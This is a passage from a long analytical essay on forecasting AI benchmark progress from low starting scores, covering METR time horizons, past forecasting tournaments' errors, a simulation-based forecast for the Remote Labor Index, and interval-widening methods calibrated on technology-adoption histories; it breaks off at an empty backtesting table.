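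That window may be short for some kinds of work. At the MIT study's growth rate, the best score on the Remote Labor Index would have risen from 2.5% to only 3.6% by November 2026. As with the workplace tasks, success on the index does not fall steeply as projects get longer, so a flat curve does not guarantee slow progress.

Several differences between the two sets of results could explain the gap. The MIT data end in the third quarter of 2025, just before the index's first results. The models in the MIT study received all the necessary information in one prompt and answered in at most 700 words, so they gained nothing from better tools, longer runs or a reviewing agent. Raters also accepted much of the models' work from the start. A forecaster with a new benchmark should look for measures that resemble it in these respects, even if they are less well known than METR's.

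### Are time horizons growing exponentially?

METR's main evidence is that a straight line fits the logarithm of the horizon well, explaining 98% of the variation among leading models since 2019. When METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks, the long-run doubling time was again 196 days, although the estimates for the three oldest models still came from the previous set.

Ge and colleagues challenged this in February 2026 and later in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They fitted their S-curve, with its turning point in June 2025, to METR's own data for 15 leading models. The S-curve matched the horizons much better than the exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

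The comparison is biased toward the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determined its shape, and they measured the errors of both fits on that same scale. Their curve also has an extra parameter, and both sets of errors come from the data used for fitting.

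Their second argument explains why growth might look exponential even if each technology behind it levels off. They treat a model's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. Progress in the basic model was slowing by late 2024, but improvements in reasoning then drove further growth. They also prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting after the one before, keeps growing until the last one levels off. On this view, METR's trend continues only if researchers keep finding breakthroughs as important as reasoning.

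Their fitted model agreed with METR's trend until about July 2026 and then leveled off, but measured horizons have clearly kept growing. In January, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would give a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. METR had already measured 27 hours by November, though the new tasks make the figures hard to compare exactly. METR's recent doubling time is about half the long-run one.

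In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must end, but argues that this doesn't tell a forecaster when. He gives the example of solar power, where official forecasts predicted year after year that growth was about to level off. Someone who expects a trend to end soon should explain which limit will stop it. Someone with no such explanation should fall back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. For a trend that is T years old, one version of the rule gives the chance that it ends within x years as:

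x/(T + x)

If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, it is seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the first reasoning model in September 2024 would raise the chance to 47% as of December 2026.

Alexander's argument about the near future is stronger, mainly because of what happened to the horizons in 2026. Ge and colleagues are right that the fit to past data could not have resolved the disagreement. For a one-year forecast, the rule gives a 12.5% chance that a seven-year trend ends, and the forecaster should assign about that probability to a slowdown. The slope of the trend is usually a larger source of uncertainty.

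### Should anyone extrapolate from tasks AI can barely do?

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that the whole approach fails for tasks that AI can hardly do. He accepts that trends work reasonably well for tasks it already does with some competence, but expects them to give forecasts that are much too slow for the others, because people imagine future AI as a better version of today's. As an example, he reprints a 2016 table of what AI could do, which didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

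Remote work was one of his examples. In March 2025, he wrote that it had no good benchmark, that current systems would do very poorly on one, and that a straight line through their scores might put success decades or centuries away. The Remote Labor Index appeared seven months later, so its scores can be used to test this claim.

If the best agent would have scored 0% in October 2023, a straight line from there to the 2.5% scored in October 2025 rises by 1.25 points a year and reaches 50% in 2063. The best score actually reached 41.3% within thirteen months, which supports Erdil's criticism of straight-line forecasts.

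A forecaster who extrapolated the log odds would have done better. By October 2025, the odds of success on earlier benchmarks had taken between about 1.1 months (FrontierMath's first months) and 4.2 months (MATH) to double. Applied to the Remote Labor Index, those rates give a score between 17% and 98% for November 2026. The range contains the result, and even its lower end is far above the straight-line forecast. But its width supports Erdil's point that early scores give little information about the pace of progress.

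Erdil's alternative is to start from the human brain, which can perform any human mental task with an amount of computing that AI developers already have. Developers still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take a total amount of computing between what researchers have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution used, with every power of ten equally likely. If the researchers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers have options that evolution lacked.

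This estimate can't replace a benchmark forecast because it is about AI that matches people in general and doesn't predict benchmark scores for the years before that. It is also very sensitive to the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

Erdil's reasoning is more useful for predicting which tasks AI will master first. He expected AI to master scientific reasoning early, because evolution has had little time to make people good at it compared with seeing and moving. By September 2026 a model had solved 98% of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, while the best agent still failed most freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety lists operating ordinary computer programs among the agents' weakest skills. A forecaster borrowing a growth rate from older benchmarks could use the same reasoning to give more weight to those that require the same skills as the new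 one.

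## How past forecasts from low scores turned out

Since 2021, several organizations have asked groups of people to forecast benchmark scores, usually about a year ahead. The best score at the time was only a few percent for some forecasts and much higher for others, so comparing the outcomes gives some idea of whether low scores are harder to forecast from. In most of these exercises, forecasters gave a median, meaning a score they thought the result was equally likely to be above or below. Some also gave a range with the probability that the result would fall inside it.

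### MATH and MMLU in 2021

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH was 6.9% at the time. They expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

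MMLU started much higher, at 44%. The forecasters expected it to reach 57.1%, and it reached 67.5%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Results on the other two benchmarks were close to the forecasts. Models scored 75.3% on recognizing videos, where the forecast was 73.0%, and 66.6% on recognizing images altered to fool them, where the forecast was 70.4%.

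The forecasters expected the odds of success on MATH to double in a year, but the odds rose 14-fold. On MMLU, they expected the odds to rise 1.7-fold, and the actual increase was 2.6-fold. They predicted a MATH score of 52% for 2025. Steinhardt found that surprisingly high at the time, but Google's Minerva almost reached it three years early.

Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day of the first deadline. If it had waited until 1 July, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The later forecasts would still have been too low, since the forecasters expected only 21% for June 2023.

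Some of the error may be due to weak incentives, with prizes averaging about $20 per person per question, and to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, said the limit had not constrained him on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Minerva's score of 50.3% in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

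A year later, forecasters started from Minerva's 50.3% on MATH and from 67.5% on MMLU, and some of their forecasts were much more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts, including his own, with the results for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month of information, got MATH roughly right, but the MMLU result was again far above their range.

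Steinhardt based his MATH forecast partly on a list of possible improvements, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. He expected only some of them to happen, but nearly all of them did. He also forgot that larger models would usually train on more data.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of forecasting on many kinds of questions) submitted forecasts in two stages, typically in July and October 2022.

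In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. According to Steinhardt, they had not accounted for Minerva, so they were in effect forecasting from a score of 7%. The record had passed 55% by June 2023, at least six months before the target date. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they knew about Minerva.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened. It lists the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes:

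| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the first three rows give the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, then the MATH and MMLU results were just above the superforecasters' 80% intervals but inside their 90% intervals, and all three results were inside the experts' 80% intervals.

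The same people were too optimistic about green technology. For instance, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore didn't come from a general habit of expecting technology to move slowly.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favors such a rule. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but the Institute found no evidence that it beat the rule either.

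### FrontierMath before and after o3

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received 421 usable responses. The questions asked for the best scores at the end of 2025. Most respondents already followed AI closely, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the results:

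| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but most respondents made it after OpenAI had announced o3's score of about 24%, so they were not forecasting from 2%. Eli Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 138 of the 413 people in the final ranking forecast before the announcement and 275 after it.

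The median forecast made before o3 was about 30 points too low, or near 11%, and o3 had already passed it by the end of 2024 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). The median forecast made after o3 was about 10 points too high, or near 50%. The overall median of 40% mixes the two groups, so it is very weak evidence of how well people can forecast from 2%. The earlier group's median is a better test, and it was far too low.

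The later group started from OpenAI's own figure, which was probably too high, since the result depended on Epoch AI's tests, where o3 never scored above 18.7%. Respondents may also have expected more jumps of the same size. Epoch AI's reviewer also overestimated progress in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and considering even 75% reasonable. About three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, but a problem's level turned out to be a poor guide to whether models could solve it.

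AI Digest told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected the odds of success to triple, which would have raised the score from 35% to about 62%. Claude Opus 4.5 set the final record by completing 32 of 39 tasks, or 82%, which was 20 points higher. Tripling the odds from 45% gives 71%, so the wrong starting score accounts for nearly half of the error. Luck could account for the rest, since the 95% Wilson interval for the final record is 67% to 91%, which includes 71%.

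The OSWorld result is also hard to compare with its forecast, because the benchmark's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

The respondents' intervals were better than their medians might suggest. Across these four benchmarks and RE-Bench, 81% of the individual 80% intervals (557 of 684) contained the result. That is very close to the intended 80%, but it is based on only five outcomes. It may also overstate how well calibrated the group was, because intervals were optional and fewer than half of the respondents gave valid ones. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 57.7% of the intervals contained the result.

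Epoch AI does not break down the FrontierMath intervals by date, so it is unknown how often those made when the score was 2% contained the actual result. One forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, who finished third overall, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, the only one that started near zero. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3.

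### LiveCodeBench Pro: 33% five years early

Scores also started low on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a more recent programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters about it between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% when the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, soon after the survey closed.

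The test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment below the article. The reader says that the top four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, and that GPT-5.2 then solved five, including those three. GPT-5.2's published score of 33% is consistent with five out of 15, but the comment is the only source for the other counts.

If the reader is right, the best score at the time of the survey was 6.7%, and the experts' forecast of 14% meant solving about one more problem. GPT-5.2 scored 19 points above the forecast. With a true success rate of 33%, the standard error on 15 problems is 12 points, so ordinary luck could explain more than half of that gap.

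Luck is unlikely to explain all of it. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would solve five or more problems only 0.2% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 14% would do so 5% of the time. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.2's true rate runs from 15% to 58%. GPT-5.2 was probably better than the experts expected any model to be by the end of 2026, but the margin could be anywhere from one percentage point to more than forty.

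A forecast of the best score also has to allow for luck, because the more models take a test, the more likely it is that one scores well by chance. If ten models, each with a true success rate of 14%, had taken the test during 2026 with independent results, there would have been a 39% chance that at least one solved five or more problems.

The experts also assumed very slow growth. A rise from 6.7% to 14% in about 13 months doubles the odds every 11 months, and a rise from 14% to 33% over the next four years doubles them every 30 months. On older benchmarks that started below 10%, the odds at first doubled every 0.9 to 4.2 months. Even if GPT-5.2 had solved only three problems, it would have passed the 2026 forecast by very early 2026.

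Not everyone on the panel expected so little. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

### Forecasts for 2026, including the Remote Labor Index

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, asked for the best score on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2026. The question copies one from AI Digest's survey for that year. In early 2026, when the best score was at most 4.17%, the 20 traders on Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* gave these probabilities:

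| Best score by 31 December 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50–60% | 7% |
| 60–70% | 6% |
| 70–80% | 5% |
| 80% or more | 4% |

The traders' median forecast was about 30%. Spreading the probability evenly within each range gives an 80% interval from about 12% to 68%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, near the 69th percentile, so the traders underestimated progress somewhat, but the score fell within their interval. Their median implied that the odds of success would double roughly every three months, much faster than the experts had assumed for LiveCodeBench Pro.

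The question counts only scores published by Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety, so the 41.3%, which Anthropic published, does not qualify. If neither organization lists a higher score, the result will be the 15.8% that the Center for AI Safety reported in the summer. That is near the forecast's 17th percentile, and the forecast would be 14 points too high instead of the 11 points too low it would be with 41.3%. The 80% interval contains both scores.

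The Manifold market *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* had only seven traders. They gave 2027 a 65% probability when the best score was 2.5%, and the question is still open.

Forecasts of time horizons are a useful comparison because they don't start near zero. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

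Cotra did better at forecasting the 50% horizon. The longest was just under five hours at the start of 2026, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% interval from 15 to about 40 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is inside that interval.

### Low starting scores and the size of the errors

To compare forecasts that started at different levels, one can divide the odds at the actual score by the odds at the median forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was right, and a ratio above 1 means it was too low.

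| Forecast | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2% | about 11% | 40.7% | about 6 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard tier | 6.7% | 14% | at least 33% | at least 3.1 |
| Remote Labor Index, Manifold | at most 4.2% | 30% | 41.3% | 1.6 |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | about 50% | 40.7% | 0.7 |
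| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| MMLU, 2021 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |

In this small sample, all four forecasts made from scores below 10% were too low, by a factor of 3.7 on average (geometric mean). Of the five made from higher scores, two were too high, and on average the five were too low by a factor of only 1.2. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that leading researchers consistently underestimate progress in their own field, which fits the forecasts from low scores better than those from higher ones.

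All the results that fell outside the forecasters' stated intervals were above them. This happened in three of the six Hypermind forecasts that Steinhardt reviewed, though 90% intervals should miss only about one time in ten. The result for MATH in 2024 was also above the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' first forecast. Two of these four misses were on MATH, where the starting score was about 7%. The other two were on MMLU, so intervals also missed where the starting score was high.

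This pattern arises partly because a record score can't fall, so a forecast that starts near zero can be far too low but only slightly too high. The 2021 forecasters expected the odds on MATH to double, so if the record hadn't moved, the ratio of actual to forecast odds would have been about 0.5. Few people notice an error that small when a benchmark stalls.

The choice of questions may also exaggerate the bias. Organizers tend to ask about benchmarks they expect to matter, and those are the ones developers work hardest to improve. The two largest errors in the table each came mainly from a single release, Minerva for MATH and o3 for FrontierMath, both during a period of unusually fast progress. Someone who multiplied every new forecast by 3.7 would be assuming that such jumps will continue at the same rate. The 275 people who forecast FrontierMath after o3 had just seen one of these jumps,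 and their median forecast was too high.

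## Building a forecast interval step by step

Many past forecasts had medians that were too low and ranges that were too narrow. To avoid this, a forecaster can state each uncertain input separately and combine them in a simulation. Each run picks one plausible value for every input and calculates one future score. The forecast is the spread of these scores over many runs.

### The simulation

1. **Starting rate.** Draw the current true success rate p₀ from its Beta distribution (successes plus one, failures plus one).
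2. **Growth rate.** Pick one of three sources at random, with stated weights: the benchmark's own trend, the growth of older benchmarks, or a general capability trend. Draw a doubling time T for the odds from that source. The monthly growth rate is k = ln 2/T.
3. **Curve.** Pick an exponential, logistic or probit curve.
4. **Ceiling.** Draw the highest attainable score, L.
5. **Jumps.** Multiply k by the number of months to the target date. Then add a random amount, because records rise in steps when developers release models. Call the total K.
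6. **Future count.** Calculate the future true rate p from the curve, then draw a number of successes from a binomial distribution with 240 tasks and probability p. If the result is below the current record, keep the current record.
7. **Quantiles.** Repeat 100,000 times and sort the scores. The 50,000th is the median, and the 10,000th and 90,000th are the ends of the 80% interval.

The three curves in step 6 are:

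- exponential: p = p₀ × e^K, up to a maximum of L
- logistic: p/(L − p) = p₀/(L − p₀) × e^K
- probit: p = L × Φ(z₀ + cK), where Φ(z₀) = p₀/L, and c makes the initial growth equal to the logistic curve's

Suppose one run starts at 4.6% with 8.8 months to go and draws a doubling time of three months, a logistic curve, a ceiling L of 95% and a jump of −0.3. Then K = 8.8 × 0.231 − 0.3 = 1.73. The ratio p/(L − p) rises from 0.051 to 0.287, so p is 21%. The binomial draw might then give 54 successes, a score of 22.5%.

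### Inputs for the Remote Labor Index

Both forecasts below are for 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3%.

| Input | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | Beta(11, 231) | Beta(39, 203) |
| Months to the target date | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Weight on the index's own trend | 20% | 50% |
| Weight on older benchmarks | 40% | 25% |
| Weight on general capability | 40% | 25% |
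| Doubling time, older benchmarks | median 3.5 months, log spread 0.6 | same |
| Doubling time, general capability | median 3.6 months, log spread 0.7 | same |
| Curve | exponential 25%, logistic 50%, probit 25% | same |
| Ceiling | uniform from 85% to 100% | same |
| Jumps | normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | same |

The log spread is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the doubling time. A spread of 0.6 puts 95% of the draws within a factor of 3.2 of the median.

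For the index's own trend, each run draws a true rate for October 2025 from Beta(7, 235) and fits the chosen curve through that rate and the starting rate. It sets any negative growth to zero, then multiplies the growth by a random factor with a log spread of 0.5, since growth on older benchmarks often changed by a factor of two or more. This trend has a weight of only 20% because in February the standard error of its growth was as large as the growth itself. By July the standard error had fallen to about a quarter of the growth.

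Six older benchmarks had usable early doubling times by February 2026: 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.7, 3.8 and 4.2 months. Their geometric mean is 1.9 months and their log spread is 0.61. The simulation uses the same spread but a longer mean of 3.5 months, because several of the measurement periods end with a jump and the list omits benchmarks that stalled.

The general trend uses the rate obtained earlier from the Epoch Capabilities Index and FrontierMath. Its standard deviation is 0.7 in natural log units, which corresponds to an error of about a factor of two.

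The size of the jumps follows from assuming that the record rises in steps of size s around a smooth trend. The record's distance from the trend is then uniform between −s/2 and s/2, with a standard deviation of s/√12. The rise from 2% to 11% on FrontierMath was a step of 1.8 in log odds, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. The simulation uses a normal distribution to allow for an occasional larger step.

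### The forecast from February 2026

In February, a forecaster had two records, 2.5% and 4.17%. The second has no date on the leaderboard of Scale AI, so the calculation assumes that it appeared on 15 February, 110 days after the first. Another 267 days remained until 9 November. A simple exponential gives:

4.17% × (10/6)^(267/110) = 14%

The logistic also gives about 14%. The assumed date affects the result almost as much as any other input. The exponential gives 17% if the score appeared on 5 February and 12% if it appeared on 28 February.

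The simulation gives these percentiles:

| Percentile | Forecast from February | Forecast from July |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 6% | 17% |
| 25th | 10% | 23% |
| 50th | 20% | 34% |
| 75th | 41% | 49% |
| 90th | 76% | 70% |

(The figures come from adding up the probabilities numerically with the ceiling at its average, not from random draws, so a reader's own run may differ by a point or two, and a little more at the 90th percentile.)

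February's median is higher than the simple extrapolation because the other two sources grow faster than the index's own trend, in which the odds doubled every 4.7 months. The result of 41.3% is at about the 75th percentile. Manifold traders had a higher median in early 2026, about 30%, and a somewhat narrower 80% interval of 12% to 68%.

An interval from 6% to 76% is not much help for planning, but it does rule out some confident claims. Anyone who was sure in February that the best score would stay in single digits through November was ignoring about a three-quarters chance that it would reach 10% or more.

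### The forecast from July 2026

DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, dates the Center for AI Safety's update to 1 July, 246 days after the first results and 131 days before 9 November. An exponential curve through the first score and the update's initially published figure of 16.1% gives 43% for November, and a logistic curve gives 36%. Using the complete figure of 15.8% lowers these forecasts to 42% and 35%. The earlier forecasts of 40% and 34% from these curves count from 6 July, when Import AI reported the score.

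The simulation's median is 34%, with an 80% interval from 17% to 70%. The actual score is at about the 64th percentile. The interval is narrower than February's mainly because this forecast covers half as many months.

Both intervals contain the result, but this is weak evidence for the method because anyone choosing the weights and medians now already knows the result, which can bias even careful choices. A fair test must use inputs recorded before the result was known, or benchmarks that weren't used to choose the inputs.

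### Which inputs widen the interval most

One way to find out is to hold one input fixed and see how much the interval shrinks.

| Change to the simulation | 80% interval from February | 80% interval from July |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% to 76% | 17% to 70% |
| Growth rate fixed at its median | 9% to 35% | 19% to 54% |
| Logistic curve in every run | 6% to 67% | 17% to 61% |
| No jumps | 7% to 73% | 21% to 65% |
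| Ceiling fixed at 100% | 6% to 80% | 17% to 72% |

The growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty, especially in February. On the log-odds scale, it adds a variance of about 2.5 to the February forecast, compared with 0.25 from jumps, 0.10 from the starting rate and 0.03 from the future count. By July, the growth rate adds only about 0.5, while jumps still add 0.25. Better data on the trend could not remove the variance from jumps, because it depends on when developers release their models.

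The starting rate's small contribution slightly understates the effect of the small early counts, because they also make the index's own growth rate uncertain, and that uncertainty is counted under growth. The choice of curve mainly affects the upper end of the interval. Nearly two thirds of the February runs that end above 80% use the exponential, which keeps its full growth rate until it hits the ceiling.

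A forecaster with a few extra hours should therefore spend them on estimating the growth rate, because narrowing the ceiling from "85% to 100%" to "92% to 97%" would barely change the forecast when scores are this low.

### Why one result near the exponential does not settle the curve

The exponential from July came within a point of the result, so it is tempting to conclude that progress on the index is exponential. But the ranking depends on which two scores the forecaster uses and how they are dated:

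| Scores and dates used | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 15.8%, both by publication | 42% | 35% |
| 2.5% by publication, 15.8% by Fable 5's release | 56% | 42% |
| 2.5% by Manus's run in mid-June 2025, 15.8% by Fable 5's release | 35% | 31% |
| 4.17% on 15 February (assumed) and 15.8% by publication | 57% | 44% |

If Fable 5's score is dated by the model's release on 9 June, the date of Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the logistic forecast is almost exact and the exponential is 15 points too high. Mixing two kinds of date is a reason to distrust the second row, but the last row also favors the logistic and uses only publication dates, one of which is a guess. In the third row, both curves are too low.

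In the simulation's July runs, a score close to 41.3% is about one and a half times as likely with a logistic curve as with an exponential, even though the exponential's simple extrapolation came closer. This is because the exponential runs are spread over a much wider range, so fewer of them land near any particular score. A forecaster who gave the exponential a weight of 25% in July should lower it to about 18% after seeing the result, and raise the logistic from 50% to about 54%. The changes are small because, when the growth rate is this uncertain, a fast curve with a low growth rate can reach the same score as a slow curve with a high one.

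### Why a fitted line's own error band is too narrow

Many forecasters skip the simulation, fit a line by least squares and report the error band that the software draws around it. Least squares finds the line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points, and the software estimates the noise from those distances.

With two scores, the line passes through both points exactly, leaving no distance between the points and the line. The estimated noise is therefore zero, and some programs will print a forecast with no error.

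The method works with three scores, but it is fragile. Fitting a line to the log odds of 2.5%, 4.17% and 15.8% gives a slope of 0.25 a month, which means the odds double every 2.8 months, and a forecast of 33% for 9 November. The typical distance from the line is 0.30 in log odds. Three points and two fitted parameters leave one degree of freedom, so the correct multiplier for an 80% band is 3.08, from Student's t-distribution, and the band runs from 10% to 68%. Assuming a normal distribution would give a multiplier of 1.28 and a band from 21% to 48%.

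Even the corrected band leaves out some uncertainty. The sampling error of the first score alone is about 0.41 in log odds, more than the estimated noise of 0.30, so the three scores happen to lie closer to a line than their sampling errors would suggest. The calculation also assumes that the curve is logistic, that the ceiling is 100%, and that the growth rate will stay the same after the last point. The band doesn't allow for errors in these assumptions, because the size of those errors can't be estimated from the scores observed so far.

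Sandberg and colleagues point out that a curve can fit known data very accurately and still forecast badly, because the missing data all lie in the future instead of being scattered at random. They call the confidence that comes from assuming a curve's later shape "spurious certainty".

Resampling the data captures only part of a forecast's uncertainty. Pimpale and colleagues estimated when models would reach 90% on two agent benchmarks by refitting their forecasting model to 10,000 random resamples of the data. The spread of the resulting dates shows how much the forecast depends on which models are in the sample. But every refit uses a straight line to relate release date to ability and the same S-shaped curve to relate ability to score, so an error in either assumption affects all 10,000 in much the same way.

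### Forecasts calibrated on 120 technologies

The natural source for the missing errors is a record of how wrong similar forecasts were. Benchmarks have too short a history to supply many cases, but technologies have spread along S-curves for centuries. Wagenvoort collected 1,362 time series and reduced them to 120 distinct technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Each had reached at least 80% of its estimated final level, so he could compare forecasts made early in its growth with what happened later.

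His preferred curve is the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which has an extra shape parameter β:

dY/dt = kY × (1 − (Y/L)^β)

Y is the amount of the technology in use, and L is its final level. With β = 1 this is the logistic equation. Wagenvoort found that β = 2/3 fits the technologies well as a group, so growth starts to slow somewhat earlier than in the logistic. On the Remote Labor Index, this curve gives 33% for November when drawn through the scores of 2.5% and 15.8% by publication date, with a ceiling of 100%. That is two percentage points below the logistic forecast.

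For each technology, he hid the data from after it had reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its final level. The forecasting method estimated the final level, growth rate, timing and noise from the visible part. It drew 10,000 plausible combinations of those four parameters and simulated a future path with random noise for each. The forecast for any date is the distribution of the 10,000 paths at that date, as in the simulation above.

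To check the intervals, he recorded the percentile of the forecast at which each actual value fell. If the stated probabilities are right, 10% of the values fall below the 10th percentile, 50% below the 50th, and so on. He measured miscalibration as the largest gap between the observed and expected shares at any percentile. For forecasts made at 5% of the final level, this gap was 0.296, or about 30 percentage points, with too many actual values in the upper tail. A likely reason is that the growth rates estimated at that stage were typically about 25% lower than those estimated from the full history.

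### Widening the intervals

Wagenvoort corrected this with a rule that leaves the median m unchanged and stretches the rest of the distribution. Each simulated value y becomes:

- m × (y/m)^w if y is above the median
- m × (y/m)^√w if y is below it

The exponent w is at least 1, and a larger w stretches the distribution more. The lower side gets the smaller exponent because the lower percentiles needed less correction. He chose w separately for each stage of growth, to bring the percentiles of the actual values as close as possible to a uniform spread:

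| Share of final level reached | Exponent w | Largest gap before widening | Largest gap after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.93 | 0.296 | 0.142 |
| 10% | 2.72 | 0.216 | 0.101 |
| 25% | 3.58 | 0.215 | 0.137 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 0.173 | 0.122 |

Suppose a forecast made at the 5% stage has a median of 10 units and an 80% interval from 4 to 30. The upper end is 3 times the median. Raising 3 to the power 1.93 gives 8.3, so the upper end moves to 83. The lower end is 0.4 times the median, and raising 0.4 to the power 1.39 gives 0.28, so the lower end moves to 2.8.

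A rule tuned on 120 technologies will look good on the same 120, so Wagenvoort left out one technology at a time, chose the exponents from the others and applied them to the one left out. For forecasts from the 5% stage, the gap was 0.145, almost the same as before. He also generated artificial histories that followed his model exactly. An exponent of only about 1.1 was enough for these, so most of the widening on real data corrects for differences between real growth and the model.

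The corrected intervals are well calibrated, but they are wide because the forecasts are rough. According to the thesis, the central forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two even from the 5% stage, but its detailed results show larger errors in the middle of the curve. For forecasts made at the 5% stage, the median error was a factor of 1.5 when the technology had reached 10% of its final level and a factor of 2.8 when it had reached half.

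His energy forecasts show how much the starting point matters. He estimates that solar power has reached about 2% of its final level and wind power about 43%. His 90% interval for solar in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 36, while his interval for wind runs from 4 to 17, a factor of about four.

A benchmark forecaster can copy the procedure more safely than the numbers. Much of the uncertainty about solar comes from its unknown final level, whereas the ceiling of a benchmark is roughly known. The exponents also depend on the curve and the set of technologies. For a logistic at the 5% stage, the best exponent was 3.37 with 120 technologies but 2.47 with a larger set of 154. All the technologies eventually succeeded, so the exponents don't account for the possibility that a benchmark stalls. The forecaster also needs to change the rule to stretch the odds instead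 of the score, because stretching the score could push it above 100%.

### Backtesting with a handful of benchmarks

The same leave-one-out check works with very few cases if the forecaster expects only a rough result. Seven older benchmarks have early doubling times, including ARC-AGI-3, which appeared after February 2026. For each one, the forecaster calculates the mean and standard deviation of the other six benchmarks' log doubling times, then forms an 80% interval of 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

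| Benchmark left out | Interval from the other six | Actual doubling time | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
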